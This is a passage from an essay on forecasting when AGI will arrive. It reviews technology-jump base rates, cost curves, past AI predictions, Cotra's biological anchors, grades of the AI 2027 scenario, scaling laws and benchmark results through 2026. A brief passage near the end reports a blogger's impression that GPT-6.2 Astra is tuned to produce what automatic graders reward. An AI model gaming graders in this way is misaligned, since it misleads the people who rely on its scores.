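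Sempere called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the sample. He then assumed that a third of those would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10 percent. Eight of his technologies overlapped with AI Impacts' cases. He had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. That is close to the third he assumed, though eight cases are weak evidence.

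Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to jump. The average wait, counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, was 88 years, or a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying this by his 10 percent chance of a large jump gives 0.1 percent a year for a technology in general, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The match is partly luck, since he left out printing, which would have made the average wait far longer, and his sample includes categories as broad as robotics and as narrow as condoms. For AI, he raised the chance of a large jump to 30 percent and the yearly rate, if AI does jump, to 2 percent, but he admitted that he had no principled method for this adjustment.

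One commenter thought the exercise missed the point. Someone with enough hindsight and archives can find a smooth curve behind almost any upheaval, but that doesn't help people who weren't watching the curve or didn't know what it meant. Western progress in shipbuilding, for example, would not have seemed gradual to Tokugawa Japan. The objection is fair if the question is whether AGI will surprise governments. It matters less for predicting when AGI will arrive, because a curve that specialists could have followed is what a forecaster needs.

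### The predictability of costs

Costs look much smoother than records. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. They tested a forecasting rule by fitting it to the data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

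Two of the rules did well. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B·e^(−mt),

where t is time and B and m are constants for each technology. Under Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B·x^(−w).

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They performed similarly because total production tended to grow exponentially. If total production x grows in proportion to e^(gt), a cost that falls in proportion to e^(-mt), as in Moore's law, also falls in proportion to x^(-w), as in Wright's law, with w equal to m/g. The data fitted this relationship closely, so a forecaster can't easily tell from them whether costs fall because time passes or because people make more of the product.

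The forecasts were useful, but their errors were considerable even over short periods and grew steadily with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

These results don't contradict AI Impacts, because the two groups chose their data in nearly opposite ways. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit of output stayed the same and they had at least ten years of unbroken figures. None of their series covered more than 39 years. Those rules leave out the moment when a new technology replaces an old one, which is when the Atlantic records jumped. AI Impacts itself found no jumps in the three trends that came closest to measuring overall value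 for money, though the data for these were poor. Even nuclear weapons weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

It can also be hard to predict when a technology will reach a particular level, even if it improves smoothly. Coal power cost about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour when Nagy and colleagues wrote, and that figure lies within their forecast ranges for the cost of solar power in both 2020 and 2030. They had decades of data and a known price to beat, but the year in which solar would become cheaper was still uncertain by more than a decade. Someone who extends a curve of AI performance to predict when AGI will arrive also has to guess what level the curve must reach.

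## How have forecasts of AI fared?

Early AI researchers had no performance curves to extend, so they guessed from the programs they had just written. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had misquoted him.

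The perceptron attracted even bolder claims. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed it as a single layer of connections that were adjusted when it gave a wrong answer. At a demonstration in 1958, a computer simulation of it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer can't recognise some simple patterns, and most researchers lost interest in neural networks for more than a decade.

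Funders lost patience with AI twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had achieved far less than its promoters had promised, and most British universities soon lost their funding for AI research. DARPA, the American defence research agency, also cut its spending on AI in the mid-1970s. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. These programs were expensive to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases, and the market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

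Sceptics cite these "AI winters" as a warning about the present boom. The winters show that enthusiasm and investment are poor evidence that AGI is near. The winters are weaker evidence that AGI is far away, because funding cuts reduce the work that might have produced it.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

A list of famous mistakes can't show what most forecasters believed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the 50 percent date if a forecaster gave probabilities, and the median answer if the source was a group of experts.

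Predicted dates for AI's arrival varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had looked about equally far ahead. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is evidence against the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that everyone should be much less certain of their predictions.

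Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant that the prediction relied only on expert judgment. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

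When Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, the groups no longer looked alike. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions put it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He warned that the data were extremely sparse. AGI researchers may know something others don't, but people who already think AGI is close are also more likely to work on it.

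The study's surviving finding is that forecasters have a moderate tendency to predict AGI in "about twenty years", whatever the year. This is a reason to give such forecasts little weight, but not to think AGI is further away than they suggest, because the database could only reveal predictions that were too early. AGI didn't exist in 2012, so every predicted date that had passed was too early, but nobody can show that a prediction of 2200 is too late until AGI arrives.

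Pessimists made mistakes too. In a talk on the same research, Armstrong said the organisers of the Dartmouth conference expected something close to AGI from a few months' work, though their proposal promised only a significant advance on some of the problems. He contrasted them with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed nine years later, in 1965, that AI had nearly reached its limit. Simon made his twenty-year forecast the same year.

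Researchers as a group were also more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong's procedure reduces a survey like this to a single median answer, so dozens of cautious researchers get the same weight as one enthusiast.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of test scores can turn out too high or too low within a few years, so they allow a fairer check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. When FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

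Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
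| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because a single mistaken belief about language models would lower all of the superforecasters' forecasts. Multiplying those forecasts together gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, but that calculation wrongly assumes the outcomes were independent.

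The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual amount. So the forecasters didn't expect slow progress in every technology.

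Superforecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case, and in this tournament they also debated the questions with specialists, so the results don't necessarily count against the outside view. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. According to FRI, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. That explanation hardly applies to the AI benchmarks, so the rules' overall success doesn't show how well they would work for AI.

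Forecasters kept underestimating some kinds of progress after 2022. In 2026 FRI reported that the median expert on a later panel had forecast a score of 14 percent that year on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent, though only on one set of the test's problems. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar miss. A forecast made that January of the longest software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too low by early March.

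### Cotra's biological anchors

Armstrong and Sotala thought the results of steady work were much easier to predict than new ideas. They complained that many forecasters inferred the date of AI from Moore's law without showing that AI needed only faster computers. Extrapolation can also go badly wrong when nobody knows what the curve means. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

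In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the most thorough forecast of this kind. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though later writers usually treat her date as a forecast of AGI. The calculation rests on effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. In simplified form:

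years to wait = log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g),

where R is the effective compute that transformative AI needs, C is the amount in the largest training run so far and g is the factor by which it grows each year. In 2020 C was about 10^23 operations, the amount used to train GPT-3. Nobody knew R, so Cotra averaged several estimates from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs and the amount that evolution used. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

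Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, examined what had gone wrong in Cotra's forecast. Alexander relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared her inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 200 percent. She also did not account for companies training each model for longer. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she forecast, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

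With a gap of twelve orders of magnitude to cross, the formula gives a wait of about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 model of Davidson's, which had extended Cotra's to include AI's contribution to research. The model's median date moved from 2043 to 2030. (This is a different model from Davidson's semi-informative prior.)

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. Its results imply that algorithms become 68 percent more efficient each year. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on image recognition but only indirectly on transformative AI. Even 68 percent would have been far too low. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the study measured progress on a fairly easy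 task. Cotra acknowledged that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The 200 percent figure is also uncertain, because companies with better algorithms may also use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

The measured inputs show that effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected. They can't confirm Alexander's claim that her date for AGI was twenty years too late, because AGI hasn't arrived. He compares her forecast with the current expectations of people in the field, which are also forecasts. The corrected date of 2030 also depends on untested biological estimates of how much compute AGI requires.

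The model's overconfidence is a clearer fault. According to Astral Codex Ten, it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, when ranges would have spread the final dates more widely. The blogger nostalgebraist had also pointed out that little work had gone into the algorithmic efficiency figure, although his main complaint was about Moore's law.

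Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether the error was innocent. One suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's answer beforehand, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to keep a respectable date. Another defended her, saying that only one suitable study existed in 2020, which left little room for such choices. The first commenter answered that Cotra made roughly five changes in 2022, when she moved her median to about 2040, and that none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Those changes show that she had room to reach an earlier date, but not that pressure had stopped her. Davidson's prior is open to the same suspicion because he adjusted his inputs partly by looking at the results.

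### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and others published in April 2025, erred the other way. In it, AI takes over all coding work early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people) by the end of that year. The scenario includes many specific predictions so that readers can check them.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each measurable prediction by its pace, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast as predicted. Averaging the scores by category put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75 percent, but they thought this gave too much weight to compute, the subject of seven predictions. In a July 2026 update, they put the pace nearer 75 percent.

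The individual grades varied widely. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI released an audit in February 2026 that found faulty tests behind many of the problems models had failed, so the benchmark may account for part of the shortfall. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

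Two of the grades also depend on corrections the authors made to their own work. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in their original model, but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research got a grade of 17 percent. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one author attributed this mostly to their having lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. The evaluation group METR had since run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

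The scenario predicted superintelligence by the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, and the overall grade implies a later date. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the same events would take 49 months, which moves superintelligence to about May 2029. At 75 percent, they would take 43 months, ending in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated mid-2030 because they expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future. All these dates assume that the scenario is wrong only about speed. The events of 2025 test only its opening, before AI starts to do most of the research, but the argument for superintelligence depends mainly on what happens after that.

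The scenario was also never a forecast that all its authors shared. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they had given up some plausibility for detail. When the scenario was published, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

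In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo described what he expected over the next five years. Alexander, who was his co-author by the time he reviewed it on Astral Codex Ten, credited him with getting nearly all of it right. Two of the misses were events that happened sooner than he expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025. He also predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda that didn't come.

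Other forecasts for 2025 were much further off than those in *AI 2027*. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. It rates as false a programmer's prediction that his project would produce AGI, which he defined as a system that could prove theorems in software as well as he could. He had offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027, and that deadline has not passed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

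### From test scores to the date of AGI

Forecasters' errors about AI vary with the year and with what they are predicting. We therefore can't correct their AGI dates as Flyvbjerg corrects railway budgets, which we could do if they always underestimated AI.

The AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results.

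| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
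| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group did much better on benchmarks than the 2022 tournament had, though it was forecasting only a year ahead and had already seen far better systems. Its largest errors were about money and public opinion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one participant reported being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The unexpectedly high revenue is also evidence against the idea that models improve on tests without becoming more useful, but it doesn't show that AGI is close, because customers will pay for systems that are far from it.

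Accuracy over one year didn't show who had the better view of AGI. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of people who expected such machines later. Epoch AI offers the plausible explanation that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree in this way, and Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away.

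A surprising score can therefore lead to two reasonable conclusions. Someone who was sure in 2022 that only something close to AGI could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad has to either expect AGI sooner or accept that the contest demanded less than they thought. The score alone isn't enough to determine which is right. If each new test also turns out to demand less than expected, a forecaster may underestimate AI's score on every one and still be right that AGI is far away. Someone who predicts every score correctly may also set the threshold for AGI too low.

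The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation in its tournament between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. A question that is still open, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, bears more directly on when AGI will arrive. In 2022 the institute's superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1 percent, and its specialists put it at 9 percent.

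## Is deep learning a different kind of method from earlier AI?

Whether a surprising score brings AGI closer depends partly on the method that produced it. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov told forecasters little about AGI, because IBM had built the machine to play chess and it could do nothing else. Many people who expect AGI soon think deep learning is different. Their argument has four steps:

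1. Earlier AI systems did one task each, and building one gave little help with the next.
2. Deep learning uses much the same method for language, images, code, mathematics and proteins.
3. Its error falls predictably as training compute grows.
4. Forecasters can therefore measure AI's progress and estimate its distance from AGI. A model like Davidson's, which counts trials without looking at how well the systems work, discards the best evidence.

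Davidson accepts the principle, since he wouldn't use a prior like his for a trend as steady as the number of transistors on a chip. According to the argument, AGI has become a similar case.

### One method, many models

The builders of an expert system had to write its rules by hand, so a program for diagnosing infections contained nothing useful for repairing engines. A neural network starts as a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of handwritten rules. In training, a computer runs an example through the formula, measures the error in the output, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. It then repeats the process with the next example.

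Nothing in this procedure is specific to a subject such as chess or grammar, and engineers use it on text, photographs, computer code and the amino acid sequences of proteins. They often use the same kind of network too. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer for translation in 2017, and others soon adapted it to images and proteins.

Earlier researchers also had general methods. In the late 1950s Newell and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, whose search procedure worked on many puzzles once somebody had translated each one into the right form. In the 1980s companies sold expert systems without the rules, so that customers could add their own. But every new subject still needed a lot of work by hand. Deep learning replaces most of that work with data. This saves a huge amount of effort for text and images, which exist in bulk, and less in fields where somebody has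 to produce the data first.

A general method also doesn't guarantee a general system. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can't translate a sentence, even though it uses much the same method as translation systems. Such examples show that researchers can build many narrow systems without a new idea for each. Language models are better evidence for the argument, because a single model can write code, translate and answer questions about medicine. It is still unclear how much these skills depend on a shared ability and how much on separate training for each.

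### A scaling law, worked through

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. The best-known one comes from the AI company DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, L, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. They fitted this formula:

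L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little data.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to criticise Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model about a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times the data, would do better for about the same compute. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

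Their published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. The DeepMind team had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, the formula gives:

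Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996

Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Having too little data raised Gopher's loss more than twice as much as its limited size did. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its extra data lowers the loss by more.

The prediction was correct. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large standard collection. This was a real test because the largest training run in one of the analyses behind the prediction used only about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated part of the work on web pages and computer code, and both times found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which supports the claim that the method behaves similarly on different kinds of data.

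The word "law" still overstates how reliable Chinchilla's formula is. Two years before Chinchilla, researchers at OpenAI had fitted a different formula, which implied that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into larger models. Companies followed it and built models that were too big for their data. More recently, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, Chinchilla's formula did poorly at predicting the error of large training runs from small ones, and did worse as the gap in compute grew.

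Developers have also stopped following Chinchilla's recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio minimises error only for a fixed training budget. Companies now often train small models on far more data than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

Error does fall fairly smoothly as compute grows, then, but the exact formula has needed repeated correction.

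### From error to ability

Suppose a company built a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data. Training it would take a hundred times the compute, and the corrected formula predicts that the error would fall from 1.974 to 1.886. Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent (as a geometric average), and the new model would give it about 15 percent. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether the new model could do an accountant's job.

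This is a serious problem for the argument, because AGI is defined by what it can do. Lower error doesn't guarantee improvement on every exam. MMLU, the collection of exam questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament, covers 57 subjects. Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 percent, but it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters also underestimated the scores. On average, 73 competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent a year later, but Chinchilla had beaten both figures by March 2022.

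Defenders of the argument can reply that Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. Lower error usually brings more ability, even if nobody can say in advance how much or in which subject. Forecasters can also avoid translating error into ability by extrapolating test scores directly, but their forecast then rests on an ordinary trend in those scores, without support from the scaling law.

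### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Chinchilla's formula describes only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program typically checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Many models now also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These "reasoning models" use more computation per question, so their performance no longer depends only on training.

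Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve, with a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time studying it. They fitted this formula to the share of problems that a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The ceiling depended on training details. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

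Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and used it to accurately predict the next 50,000. This shows that reinforcement learning can be predictable too, but the prediction covered only a doubling of compute. They also measured success mainly on mathematics problems from the same collection they used for training.

Training a model on one subject doesn't always make it better at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

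They also asked whether the training had taught the models anything new or only made them use existing skills more often. On most mathematics tests, training made the models more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but they solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. The trained Qwen model used fewer strategies, an average of 2.66 per question instead of 3.24. But about 13 percent of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

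These results are evidence that training in one subject doesn't reliably produce general reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the leading systems, which are probably much larger than these models of 12 and 14 billion parameters and are trained on many subjects at once. But if developers have to train for each subject, deep learning looks a little more like expert systems, except that developers supply checkable problems instead of writing rules by hand.

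### Test scores up to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. This change came from methods that Chinchilla's formula doesn't cover, so nobody could have used the formula to predict it.

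Scores on two of the hardest tests rose even more abruptly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent when the test launched in July 2025, according to the news site QbitAI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, as reported in ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on simple games they have never seen, without instructions. People can solve essentially all of the games. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Astra scored 62.7 percent six months later.

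| Measure | Earlier best | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 136.6 (o1-mini, September 2024) | 166 | Many benchmarks combined |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% | 50 original problems, then a corrected set of 43 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% | Standard harness |

The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections alone could hardly account for a rise from 5 to 97.6 percent, but they make the exact size of the gain uncertain. The test also has little room left to measure further progress, since no model can score above 100 percent. The rise took only 14 months, so a forecaster had little time to establish a trend.

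Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness that let it keep its reasoning. It also used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels. This score is arguably the better guide to what the system can do in practice, since people also remember their last move. Astra's lower score with the standard harness is more useful for comparing models, and it was still more than a hundred times the best score in March.

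Comparisons between companies raise similar problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) puts the company's newest model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score covers all 122 tasks and Anthropic's only 113. The leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over from Fable.

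Choices like these can determine which company leads by a few points, but they can't explain the general rise in scores, which appears on many tests run by different organisations.

### Benchmarks and jobs

The leading models are good at a wide range of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2, and first on tests of scientific research, building 3D scenes and planning a robot's actions. No AI system before deep learning could have attempted all three kinds of task.

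Progress has also been fairly even in the two fields that forecasters watch most. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the September model 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software, a gap equal to about five months of progress at 14 points a year. The similar scores may reflect a shared ability, but they may also reflect reinforcement learning, which suits both fields because programs can check answers automatically. They are therefore little evidence about progress on work that is harder to check.

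That work seems to be going less well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index. This is one small organisation's judgment about its own work, but it directly compares high benchmark scores with the job performance they are supposed to predict.

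*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first but did badly at software engineering. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also thought it was very good at producing what an automatic grader would reward. This is his impression, based partly on other users' complaints, but it is what one would expect if training had mostly rewarded answers that a program could check.

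The argument therefore remains weak on jobs, though that could change. Developers now build benchmarks from real spreadsheets and legal assignments, and scores on those are rising too. The objection that benchmarks aren't jobs will weaken if models start to pass trials like Hong's.

Measuring the distance to AGI is harder still. Nobody knows what score on the Capabilities Index would correspond to AGI, or whether any score would. The comparison with transistors fails here, because forecasters of transistor counts can directly measure the quantity they are predicting. In the comments on *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, the essayist imagined a scale from 0 in the 1950s to 100 at AGI, but couldn't say whether AI had reached 5, 0.5 or 0.05. Most people today would choose a higher number, but they would still have trouble agreeing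 on one.

The essay attributes this to the lack of a theory. Researchers find working designs by trial and error, without a mathematical account of why they work, so their forecasts may be little better than a layperson's extrapolation. One commenter replied that the people who wrote rule-based programs understood them well, yet it would have been a mistake to trust their dates for AGI. Another pointed out that if nobody understands why deep learning works, nobody can be confident that it will stop working before AGI either.

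So test scores contain information that Davidson's trials leave out. Someone who knew only that AGI hadn't arrived by September 2026 would not know whether AI systems failed almost every unfamiliar game or solved most of them. But the scores are a much better measure of how much AI has improved than of how much more it must improve to reach AGI.

### Learning after training

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. After that, the model can use new information only if it appears in the context window, the text the model can process at once. A new employee, by contrast, keeps getting better at the job for months. AGI, as Davidson defines it, would also have to do work that people do well only after long experience with a particular firm or client.

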